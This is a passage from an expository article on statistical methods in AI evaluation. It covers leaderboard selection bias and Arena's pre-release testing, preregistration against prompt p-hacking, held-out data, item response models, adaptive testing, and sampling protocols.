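Arena replied that the margins of error on those two scores overlap. They do, but a developer who publishes the best of many scores benefits from this kind of chance difference. The margins were about ±20 points, so the standard error was about 10, and the highest score among 27 equally good variants would be about 20 points too high on average.

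Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. It also objects that the gains in the paper's simulation depend on a spread the researchers chose. The simulation figures are hard to rely on, since the paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. But even 11 points can matter. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top model beat the 20th in only 58% of votes. That corresponds to a gap of about 56 points, so 11 points would be worth three or four places.

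Arena also argues that pre-release testing helps developers find their best model. This is a fair point when the variants really differ, because part of the winner's lead is then real. It applies only if the developer releases the winning variant. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters.

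Arena has since changed its rules, but less than Singh and colleagues wanted. They had asked it to publish every score permanently and to limit private variants, for example to three at a time. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026) allows every developer to test several variants, subject only to Arena's capacity, and private results still go only to the developer. A model that Arena tested before release now has a "preliminary" score until it collects enough new votes. If the earlier votes stay in the average, the new ones reduce the bias without removing it. An 11-point excess from 3,000 votes would still be about 5.5 points after 3,000 more. Arena also has a commercial interest in such testing. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

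Hays and colleagues propose a remedy for a related trick, in which a developer openly submits several copies of one model. Each developer has to rank its own models, and if the votes contradict that ranking, all the models involved get the lowest of their scores. If Cohere had ranked the copy with 1052 points first, both copies would have received 1052. The copy ranked first gets the score it would have had alone, so extra copies bring almost no advantage. As in preregistration, the developer has to name its best model without relying on the votes, but the proposal doesn't cover private tests.

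### Committing to a model that doesn't exist yet

In medicine or psychology, preregistration works well because researchers usually register a plan before they collect any data. Someone evaluating a released AI model can run it on the whole test in an afternoon, register the plan that gave the best result, and then repeat that run as the official one. Preregistration would then give no protection against selection bias, even though the registration date was genuine.

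In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose that researchers develop their procedure on current models, register it together with a rule for which future models qualify, and run it on the first qualifying model released afterwards. Nobody outside the company developing that model can have tried the procedure on it beforehand.

They were concerned with researchers who use AI models to label data and keep changing the prompt until the labels support a claim. To find out how often such a manipulation would survive a change of model, they used two tasks with known answers:

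- Models sorted 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020 into human and AI-written. All of them should be human, so a result of 3% or more "AI" counted as a successful manipulation.
- Models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day should win about half the time, so 53% or more counted as a success.

The team tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models, varying the wording, examples and technical settings. It registered the protocol on 25 March 2026 and then tested six models released later. The first was xAI's Grok 4.20, which came out six days after registration.

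Seven manipulations worked on GPT-5.4, but only one of them worked on the next model, Grok 4.20. Across all 20 models, 17 of 23 successes on the reviews failed to carry over to the next model, as did 32 of 44 on the diaries. Even a researcher who registered the most promising configuration would have failed at least 60% of the time.

The count of seven successes depends on using GPT-5.4 for the comparison, a choice the plan had not settled. GPT-5.4 came out shortly before registration and was not on the registered list of earlier models. Using GPT-5.3 instead gives five successes in the published results, none of which carried over. The choice did no harm here, but it shows that even a careful plan can easily leave a decision open.

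The diary result also needs some caution because the threshold of 53% was low. Coin tosses would reach it about 31% of the time with 100 pairs, and the manipulations carried over in 27% of cases. Many of the manipulations probably met the threshold by luck in the first place. Only two of the diary results reached 59%, the level a conventional significance test would require with 100 pairs. A manipulation with a strong, consistent effect might carry over to a different model more often.

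For capability tests, preregistration should protect better against prompt tuning than against biased task selection. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found that models largely agree on which exam subjects are hard. Other models' average accuracy in each subject correlated at 0.83 with the tested model's accuracy. A critic who collects tasks that today's models fail can therefore expect the next model to struggle with many of them too. Preregistration also works only for outside evaluators, because the next model's developer has access to it before release.

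### One look at the test data

An evaluator can get similar protection by keeping some data unseen. Blandfort and Pawar studied whether models can predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure. They split their data into development and test sets, explored the development set freely, and wrote down 13 claims with numerical limits before scoring the test set once.

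In the test data, nine claims held as written, one held partly and three failed. In the development data, models' predictions on two of the evaluations had correlated better with their own behaviour than with that of other models, by 0.21 and 0.17, suggesting some special self-knowledge. In the test data, the differences were −0.11 and 0.03. Another apparent gain fell from 0.22 to −0.01. The third failure was milder because the test found no sign that frontier models describe themselves better than small ones, but was too imprecise to rule out a modest advantage.

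Without the second data set, the first two patterns could easily have been reported as findings. But nine in thirteen is not a general success rate, because some claims were easy to satisfy, such as several with upper limits 0.10 above the development value.

The same method would work for a capability profile. An evaluator could look for strengths and weaknesses in half of a random sample, register the most striking ones, and check them on the other half. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 50% in every GDPval occupation. With five tasks per occupation, it would score 80% or more by luck in about eight occupations, and it would do so again in only one or two of those on five new tasks each.

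### Locking the scoring rule

Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, registered the scoring rules with unusual care. The study describes imaginary or historical physics in everyday language, such as a world where force produces speed instead of acceleration. Models have to work out the rules, state them precisely and predict what happens in new situations. Before collecting results, Zhang put the prompts, pass criteria and judging scripts into a file and computed its *hash*, a short code that changes if even one character in the file changes. Software checks the file against the hash whenever someone saves a new version and rejects unannounced edits. Zhang can correct a mistake only by publishing a new version and flagging the change.

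The scoring rule changed which model scored higher. To pass a trial in the world with altered forces, a model had to pass three stages and produce a well-organised set of rules. Claude Opus 4.7 passed three of five trials and GPT-5.5 passed two. Without the organisation requirement, Claude would still have passed three, but GPT-5.5 would have passed all five. Five trials are too few to rank the models reliably, but an author who favoured either model could have chosen the rule that suited it after seeing the results, and defended that choice.

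A preregistered threshold can still be badly chosen. In *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary*, İşcan (2026) predicted that a prompt telling a model to test its own code like a sceptical scientist would raise its success rate by 5 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 already solved 95.1% of the problems without the prompt, so a 5-point rise would have required a score above 100%. It scored 95.7% with the prompt and 96.9% with a placebo prompt of similar length. Preregistration prevented İşcan from presenting the 0.6-point rise as a success, but a short pilot would have shown that the test was too easy.

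### Objections to registering in advance

Researchers can preregister a study and still explore the data, as long as they say which results they had planned. Blandfort and Pawar noticed only after opening the test data how much more favourably models describe themselves than "AI agents in general", so they reported the pattern as unregistered. People often worry that preregistration will discourage exploration, which produces many of the most interesting results in a young field. That could happen mainly if reviewers come to treat unregistered work as second-rate.

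Another objection is that new models appear so quickly that a plan is soon out of date. Thomas and colleagues register a rule for choosing models instead of a list of names, which makes frequent releases an advantage because the wait for a new model is short. Someone who registered on a random day during their study would have waited a median of about ten days. But settings that suited older models can fail on a new one. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave too few valid answers on the diary task, so the registered rules excluded it. In a capability test, such an exclusion could hide either a real weakness or an unsuitable set-up. The plan should therefore require evaluators to report excluded models, and it should allow a clearly labelled second run.

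The most serious objection is that people can run the test first and register later. Registering a plan and then waiting for the next model to test it on prevents this for outsiders. Using a newer model without registering does not prevent it, because four of the six later models still had at least one configuration that produced a false result. Researchers could also register many plans privately and reveal only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues point out that the registry AsPredicted blocks near-duplicates and that another, OSF, eventually makes registrations public. These measures make cheating harder, but a determined researcher could still spread plans across accounts or registries.

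### What a sampling protocol should fix

The template that Thomas and colleagues provide covers models, prompts, exclusions and analysis, but it doesn't ask how researchers draw the items. Their own study used the first 100 suitable entries in each dataset, which fixes the choice without making it random. A protocol for representative sampling needs more, as in this example for an accounting firm:

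| Decision | What to register |
|---|---|
| Sampling frame | All job tickets closed in 2026, with the date of the export and a hash of the list |
| Random seed | The procedure for drawing tickets, and the future public event that will supply the seed |
| Exclusions | Tickets that contain medical data or require a visit to a client, with a count of each |
| Replacement of unusable tasks | Who decides that a ticket is unusable, and a reserve list in random order for each month |
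| Weights | The inclusion probability of each ticket, and whether the average counts tickets or hours |
| Runs | Models, prompt, attempts, budget, scoring rule and a promise to publish every result |

A *random seed* is the number that starts a random number generator, so the same seed and frame always give the same draw. An evaluator who has results for the whole frame could try 27 seeds and keep the most flattering sample, which would again gain about two standard errors. Taking the seed from next week's lottery numbers prevents this. Publishing a hash of the frame instead of the frame itself proves that nobody changed the frame later and keeps the tasks out of training data.

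Replacing unusable tasks needs care because they are seldom typical, as the software benchmarks showed. Suppose 40 of 200 sampled tickets lack a file and can't be tested. A model succeeds on 80% of the usable tickets but would have succeeded on only 40% of the others, so its true rate is 72%. Replacing the 40 with usable tickets restores the sample size but gives 80%, which is still too high. The evaluator should also report the lowest and highest possible rates for the original sample, which are 64% if the model would have failed all 40 and 84% if it would have completed them all.

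Registering a sampling frame prevents an evaluator from switching to a more convenient one after seeing the scores, and it gives critics a chance to object before the test begins. Registration doesn't remove bias from the frame, so the evaluator still has to find out what work the frame leaves out. If a firm's log omits advice that staff give by telephone, so does every registered sample from it.

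## Item response models: separating ability from the difficulty of the tasks

An evaluator often has to use results on tasks that somebody else picked, when it is too late to register a plan or draw a better sample. If the only problem is that the tasks were too easy or too hard, a statistical adjustment may correct the comparison. Item response models make this adjustment by estimating each AI model's ability and each task's difficulty together. Examiners have long used them to compare students who answered different questions.

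### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The two-parameter version, which is common in AI testing, gives the chance that an AI model succeeds on a task as

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a × (θ − b))).

Here θ (theta) is the AI model's ability and b is the task's difficulty, both on the same scale. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of success. The task's *discrimination*, a, sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A model one unit above a task's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time if a is 1 and 95% of the time if a is 3.

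Suppose a model has an ability of 1 and every task has a discrimination of 1. A promoter tests it on tasks with a difficulty of −1 and reports a success rate of 88%. A critic uses tasks with a difficulty of 2 and reports 27%. Rearranging the formula gives the ability that a success rate p implies:

θ = b + ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) ÷ a.

For the promoter this is −1 + 2 = 1, and for the critic it is 2 − 1 = 1. Both tests imply the same ability, although one success rate is more than three times the other. In the earlier example, where a model succeeded on 95% of routine coding tasks and 30% of tricky scheduling tasks, a difference of 3.8 units in difficulty would explain the whole gap.

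The evaluator first needs to know the task difficulties, which software estimates from a table of results for many AI models on the same tasks. The software searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make the observed results most likely. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) show in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that a model's ability estimate is the ability at which the expected number of successes equals the actual number, with each task weighted by its discrimination. Two models with the same number of successes can therefore get different ability estimates.

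The scale has no natural zero, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty wouldn't change any predictions. Takayama and Shimizu set the average ability of a reference group to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. On that scale, an ability of 1 means one standard deviation better than the average model in the group. It doesn't measure how much of a job the model can do.

The adjustment is most useful when AI models have taken different tests. In simulations from *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026), plain averages ranked systems badly when many results were missing and tasks varied widely in difficulty, while item response estimates recovered the right order. But the simulated results came from the two-parameter formula itself, so they show only how well the method works when its assumptions are true.

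### Why easy tasks stop separating strong models

The same formula shows how much an evaluator can learn from each task. Let u be 1 if the model succeeds and 0 if it fails. The logarithm of the probability of that result is

u × ln P + (1 − u) × ln(1 − P).

Its slope as ability changes works out to a × (u − P), which measures how strongly the result pulls the ability estimate up or down. A surprising result pulls hard and an expected one hardly at all. The variance of this slope is the *information* in the task. Since u has a variance of P × (1 − P),

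information = a² × P × (1 − P).

If the results are independent, information adds up over tasks, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. The table uses a discrimination of 1.

| Ability minus difficulty | Success rate | Information per task | Standard error from 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
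| 2 | 88% | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.53 |

When ability exceeds difficulty by four units, a task provides about a fourteenth as much information as a well-matched one. An evaluator would need about 2,800 such tasks to measure ability as precisely as with 200 well-matched ones.

This is a problem for representative samples of ordinary work. Suppose most of an office's tasks are four units below one model's ability and five units below another's. Out of 200 tasks, the weaker model would fail about four and the stronger about one, a difference that could easily be chance. On 200 tasks matched to the weaker model's ability, they would succeed on about 100 and 146. The easy sample still correctly measures how much of the office's work each model can do, which is 98% or more for both, but it can't show which model would do better on harder tasks. Tasks four units too hard are just as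 uninformative, which is why the rows of zeros on GDPx can't be used to rank the models.

### Choosing questions to suit each model

*Adaptive testing* avoids both problems by choosing each question according to the answers so far. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman et al., 2025) applied it to language models. Its method, Fluid Benchmarking, starts every model on the same question and estimates the model's ability from the answer. It then picks the unused question that is most informative at that ability level, updates the estimate, and repeats until it has asked a set number of questions. A correct answer therefore usually leads to a harder question.

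Hofmann and colleagues estimated the difficulties and discriminations from published results for 102 language models on six benchmarks, fitting a separate single-ability formula to each benchmark. They then tested 61 to 94 saved versions of each of six other models, taken during training. The table compares three methods by ranking error and fluctuation. Ranking error is how many places off a model's predicted rank on one benchmark was when the team predicted it from another benchmark that targets the same ability. Fluctuation is how much a model's score moved up and down during training, relative to its overall change.

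| Method | Ranking error, 10 questions | Ranking error, 500 questions | Fluctuation, 10 questions | Fluctuation, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, plain average | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random questions, ability estimate | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

With ten questions, Fluid Benchmarking halved the ranking error. Over half of that gain came from estimating ability instead of averaging, and the rest from choosing which questions to ask. With 500 questions, choosing them hardly improved the ranking but still halved the fluctuation. Late in one model's training, its plain score on the HellaSwag benchmark stayed flat while its estimated ability kept rising, because the harder questions could still show improvement.

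The method also avoided faulty questions. Random sets of 100 MMLU questions contained an average of 0.75 questions with a wrong answer key, compared with 0.01 in the sets that Fluid Benchmarking chose. Strong models are not much more likely than weak ones to give the answer that a faulty key marks as correct, so these questions have low discrimination and the method seldom picks them. Favouring high discrimination could be a disadvantage for anyone who wants a capability profile. A sound question that requires an unusual skill can also have low discrimination, because general ability doesn't predict who will get it right. The method may therefore skip questions on which generally strong models are unexpectedly weak.

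Adaptive testing is nearly the opposite of representative sampling. If all questions discriminated equally and the bank held enough at every level of difficulty, each model would get about half of its questions right. The raw score would then measure neither ability nor success at work, and the results would depend entirely on the estimated difficulties. These estimates are least reliable for the hardest questions. Hofmann and colleagues point out that questions which none of the 102 models answered correctly all get the same maximum difficulty. A much stronger new model would soon reach those questions, and the formula couldn't rank them by difficulty. They recommend updating the estimates regularly with results from newer models.

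### Small sets of tasks for agents

Agent benchmarks have fewer tasks than language benchmarks, and each attempt costs far more. The results also depend on the *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) used past results from eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds to study whether a smaller set of tasks could replace a full benchmark.

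Ndzomga keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. By the formula above, a task at either end of that range still has 84% of the maximum information. The rule removed between 44% and 70% of the tasks in seven of the eight benchmarks. The eighth, SciCode, had only four of its 65 tasks in that range, too few for the method to be useful.

Across the main comparisons, agents' ranks on the reduced sets had an average correlation of 0.94 with their ranks on the full benchmarks, and the lowest correlation was 0.87. For random sets of the same size, the lowest was 0.54. It was 0.56 for an automatic procedure that repeatedly added whichever task most improved its predictions for past agents, because the procedure overfitted to those agents. Choosing the hardest tasks gave the worst results on average, because agents can't be ranked when they all fail.

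Predicting the full score was much harder than predicting the agents' order. Ndzomga measured the score predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every agent the average score. R² was 0.90 for one new agent but 0.65 for agents with an unseen scaffold, and it fell below zero on a web-browsing benchmark. The first two figures are somewhat high because they use the best selection method for each benchmark. Averaged over all the methods, they were 0.74 and 0.50. The rank correlation fell much less, from 0.91 to 0.87.

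A new scaffold might make an agent better only at tasks that need web searches. The reduced set may have too many or too few of those tasks, which would change how the reduced set's score relates to the full score. Tasks of medium difficulty also become easy when much stronger agents arrive, and someone then has to run the full benchmark again to choose new ones.

Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, tested how well such sets estimate success rates. They selected 20% of the tasks in each of ten agent benchmarks and compared each agent's success rate on those tasks with its rate on the full benchmark. The table gives the median error in percentage points for three of the selection methods. The second picks the tasks whose solve rate among the other agents was closest to 50%. The third groups tasks by traits such as software project and length, and takes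 some from each group.

| Benchmark | Random tasks | Medium-difficulty tasks | Tasks from each category |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 3.3 | 12.6 | 1.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 3.0 | 20.4 | 3.6 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 9.3 | 31.1 | 4.4 |
| USACO | 4.2 | 12.3 | 13.8 |
| GAIA | 5.9 | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The errors for medium-difficulty tasks are large because Asgari and colleagues used the plain success rate on those tasks, without an item response correction. The typical agent solved about 73% of SWE-bench Verified, but the method picked tasks that about half of the agents solve. Ndzomga warns against using the plain success rate this way and recommends publishing only rankings from a reduced set, so the two studies don't conflict.

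The random sets had about the error that theory predicts. For 100 tasks drawn from 500 at a success rate of 73%, the expected error is 3.2 points, and the table shows 3.3. Taking tasks from each category was often more accurate than random sampling, and had the lowest error on five of the ten benchmarks. But this method takes the longest tasks in each category first instead of drawing them at random, and on the programming contest USACO its error was three times that of random sampling. Drawing at random within each category would spread the tasks across categories in the same way and keep the inclusion probabilities known.

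Asgari and colleagues also had an AI judge pick the tasks that looked hardest. On SWE-bench Verified, 53 of the 100 tasks it chose exposed a failure, compared with about 27 in a random set. Finding failures this way helps developers, but on most of the benchmarks, the success rate on the judge's tasks estimated the overall rate much less accurately than the rate on a random set would.

### When one number can't describe a model

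The two-parameter formula gives each AI model a single ability, so a model with a higher θ must have a better chance on every task. Suppose a model has an ability of 3 in text work and −1 in spatial work, such as reading floor plans. If every task has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1, the model succeeds on 88% of text tasks and 12% of spatial tasks. An evaluator who fits a single ability to these results will get an estimate that depends on the mix of text and spatial tasks.

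| Text tasks in the test | Success rate | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 2.4 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 20% | −0.4 |

Selection bias returns even after a perfect adjustment for difficulty, because a promoter could fill the test with text tasks and a critic could fill it with spatial ones. Someone who reads only the ability estimate would also miss the model's weakness in spatial work. With 90% text tasks, the formula predicts a success rate of 80% for both kinds of task, and the weakness appears only as a large prediction error on the remaining tenth of the test.

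The problem is worse if all AI models share the weakness. Suppose every model is four units worse at spatial work than at text. The software can fit those results perfectly by making each spatial task four units more difficult, which leaves no prediction errors to investigate. An item response model therefore can't distinguish tasks that are hard in themselves from tasks that AI is generally bad at. The 3.8 units that separated routine coding from tricky scheduling could also hide a shared weakness in scheduling. To find out, the evaluator needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from AI results, such as how well people do on the same tasks. The psychologists who argued about overconfidence had a similar problem, because they measured difficulty by the same answers they were trying to explain.

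In real results, a single ability seems to fit some tests much better than others. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) compares scores on mathematics problems (MATH 500) and on writing logical proofs. DeepSeek 3.1 scored 91.5% on MATH 500 and 49% on the proofs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91% and 94%. If the tasks within each test were equally difficult and had a discrimination of 1, the gap on the proofs would make Gemini 2.8 units more able, and it should have scored about 99% on MATH 500. This calculation is rough, and a few faulty or extremely hard problems could have held both MATH 500 scores down, but the models may also differ in more than one ability.

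Takayama and Shimizu tested whether a single ability explains success within MMLU subjects, using results from about 6,500 models. If it does, models that do well on one question in a subject should tend to do well on the others. In high school psychology, a single underlying factor accounted for 64% of the variation in results. In abstract algebra it accounted for 26%, and a second factor was more than half as strong. In high school mathematics, 121 of the 270 questions had zero discrimination, meaning that success on them didn't rise with estimated ability. Most of the models were open models from an archived leaderboard, and newer models might show a different pattern.

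### Models with several abilities

An obvious remedy is to give each AI model several abilities. For two, the formula becomes

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(a₁ × θ₁ + a₂ × θ₂ − d))).

The task has a separate discrimination for each ability, and d sets how hard it is overall. If a₂ is zero, the second ability is irrelevant to that task. This version can represent a model that is strong in text and weak in spatial work, but it assumes that strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. That is unrealistic for a task like checking a written description against a floor plan, where a model that reads very well but can't interpret the plan will still fail.

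*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) keeps an overall ability for each AI model but also places models and tasks as points in an abstract space, so that a model does better on tasks near its own point. Two models with the same overall ability can then succeed on different tasks.

Both versions require more estimates for every task from the same limited results. Hofmann and colleagues got worse results when they modeled several abilities at once than when they modeled one ability per benchmark. The usual estimation methods also tend to assume that abilities follow a normal distribution. *Multidimensional Item Response Theory under General Latent Distributions* (2026) finds in simulations that when this assumption is false, a method that doesn't rely on it estimates the task parameters more accurately. Even if accurate estimates showed that success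 depends on two abilities, a person would have to look at the tasks to decide whether the second one was spatial reasoning or just familiarity with a file format.

### Rating what each task demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, label the abilities first. They wrote scales for 18 demands a task can make, such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and knowledge of natural science. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above, with a description and three example questions for each level. GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. For a sample of the questions, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the levels five people agreed on.

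A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate it, Zhou and colleagues use only questions on which no other demand is rated higher, which limits the influence of other weaknesses. They then fit a curve to the success rate at each level. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, with an average success rate of 62% on the questions used. If an evaluator repeated the level-5 questions 500 times, the model's average would drop below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3 because its success rate at each level would not change.

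Because the demand ratings don't depend on how other AI models did, a weakness that all models share no longer makes the tasks seem harder than they are. If every model fails questions that need only moderate spatial reasoning, all of them get a low estimate of spatial ability.

Demand ratings protect less against picked tasks than the Llama example suggests, because the example repeats the same questions, which can't change the success rate at any level. A critic could instead drop the level-4 questions that Llama answers correctly, which would lower both the success rate at that level and the estimated ability. Demand ratings correct for choosing high levels, but not for choosing questions within a level according to the model's results.

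The scales help predict success on individual questions. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program on the ratings and each model's past results to predict the chance of success on each question. A randomly chosen success got a higher predicted chance than a randomly chosen failure 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 81% for kinds of task that the program hadn't seen and 75% for new benchmarks. Fine-tuning a language model on the text of the questions, which takes much more computation, worked equally well on familiar tasks but less well on new ones.

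The profiles look plausible. Larger models had more knowledge, while models trained to reason step by step were better at logic, at finding relevant information and, more surprisingly, at understanding other people's beliefs and intentions. But only about 300 questions supported the last finding, and few of the benchmarks needed much spatial reasoning, so the profiles are least certain in some of the areas where a weakness would be most interesting. The questions are all text, and the newest of the 15 models date from early 2025. Several models already had abilities above 5 on some scales, where there were too few questions, so a profile of a current model would need much harder ones.

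With ratings, evaluators can also choose tasks before any model has attempted them. *Scales++* (2025) uses the ratings to select small subsets of benchmarks, which avoids the expensive first round of runs that Ndzomga's method requires.

### Too few models to measure difficulty

Estimating the difficulty of a task requires results from many different AI models, just as estimating a model's ability requires many tasks. Takayama and Shimizu found in simulations that the error in the task estimates falls with the square root of the number of models, so halving the error takes four times as many models. Running the same model repeatedly reduces random variation in its answers but doesn't increase the number of models.

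Suppose each model's result provides 0.2 units of information about a task's difficulty, and the models' abilities and the task's discrimination are known. With 20 models, the margin of error on the task's difficulty is about 1 unit either way. For a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty, the estimated chance of success could then be anywhere from 27% to 73%. The margin falls to 0.44 with 100 models and 0.14 with 1,000.

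Hofmann and colleagues had results from 102 models on their language benchmarks, but seven of Ndzomga's eight agent benchmarks had results from only 13 to 38 agents. Tests with expensive human grading, like GDPval, are even less likely to reach 100. The number of models can also be misleading because many are adapted versions of one another. Takayama and Shimizu found that models derived from Mistral's formed a separate group in some results, so a hundred of them would provide less information than a hundred unrelated models.

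They suggest getting more information from each model by using the probability it assigns to the correct answer, not just whether its answer was right. In their simulations, which started with right-or-wrong results from 100 models, adding probabilities from 50 more models improved the task estimates slightly more than adding right-or-wrong results from 100 more. But many developers don't release these probabilities, and an agent that works for hours on a report has no "correct option" to assign a probability to.

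Published averages alone are not enough to make any of these estimates. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish every task's result, which would also let others check whether a benchmark measures one ability or partly tests formatting. Ndzomga makes a similar request for agent benchmarks and notes that it would cost almost nothing, because the evaluator already has the data.

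### When difficulty changes with the language

Estimates of question difficulty and discrimination from one setting may not hold in another. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested just over 100 small models on translated versions of the same questions, including 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages. It estimated each question's difficulty and discrimination separately for each language, then measured how well the estimates agreed across languages on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement on the mathematics problems was 0.53 for difficulty and only 0.19 for discrimination.

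Some languages are harder for models overall, and the method can adjust for this. After making that adjustment, Dhar and colleagues found that 48% of the mathematics problems and 32% of the MMLU questions they tested had become significantly easier or harder relative to English. The shifts were most common in Swahili. Across both benchmarks, the average shift changed the chance of success by about 22 percentage points. Difficulties estimated in English would therefore give misleading ability estimates in Swahili, especially if someone picked the questions that shifted most in one direction.

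A simpler formula can transfer better between languages. Dhar and colleagues chose subsets of MMLU questions in one language and used them to rank models in another. The ranks had a correlation of 0.88 with those on the full benchmark when the formula included only difficulty, but 0.78 when it also included discrimination. Choosing questions by their average success rate worked as well as the simpler formula.

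### How common each task is

Even perfect estimates of ability and difficulty don't show how often each kind of task occurs. Those frequencies have to come from a sample of the work itself, as with the reweighted results for hard tasks.

Difficulty ratings can make it unnecessary to run the model on every job in such a sample. An employer could draw 1,000 past jobs at random, have software rate their demands, and use the ratings to predict the model's chance of success on each. Suppose the predictions average 82%. The employer then runs the model on a random 100 of those jobs, where the predictions average 81% but the model succeeds on only 75%. Subtracting the 6-point difference from 82% gives an estimate of 76% for all the work in the sampling frame. This estimate is more precise than one from the 100 tested jobs alone if the ratings predict success well. Poor predictions make it less precise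 but don't bias it, because the employer drew both sets of jobs at random.
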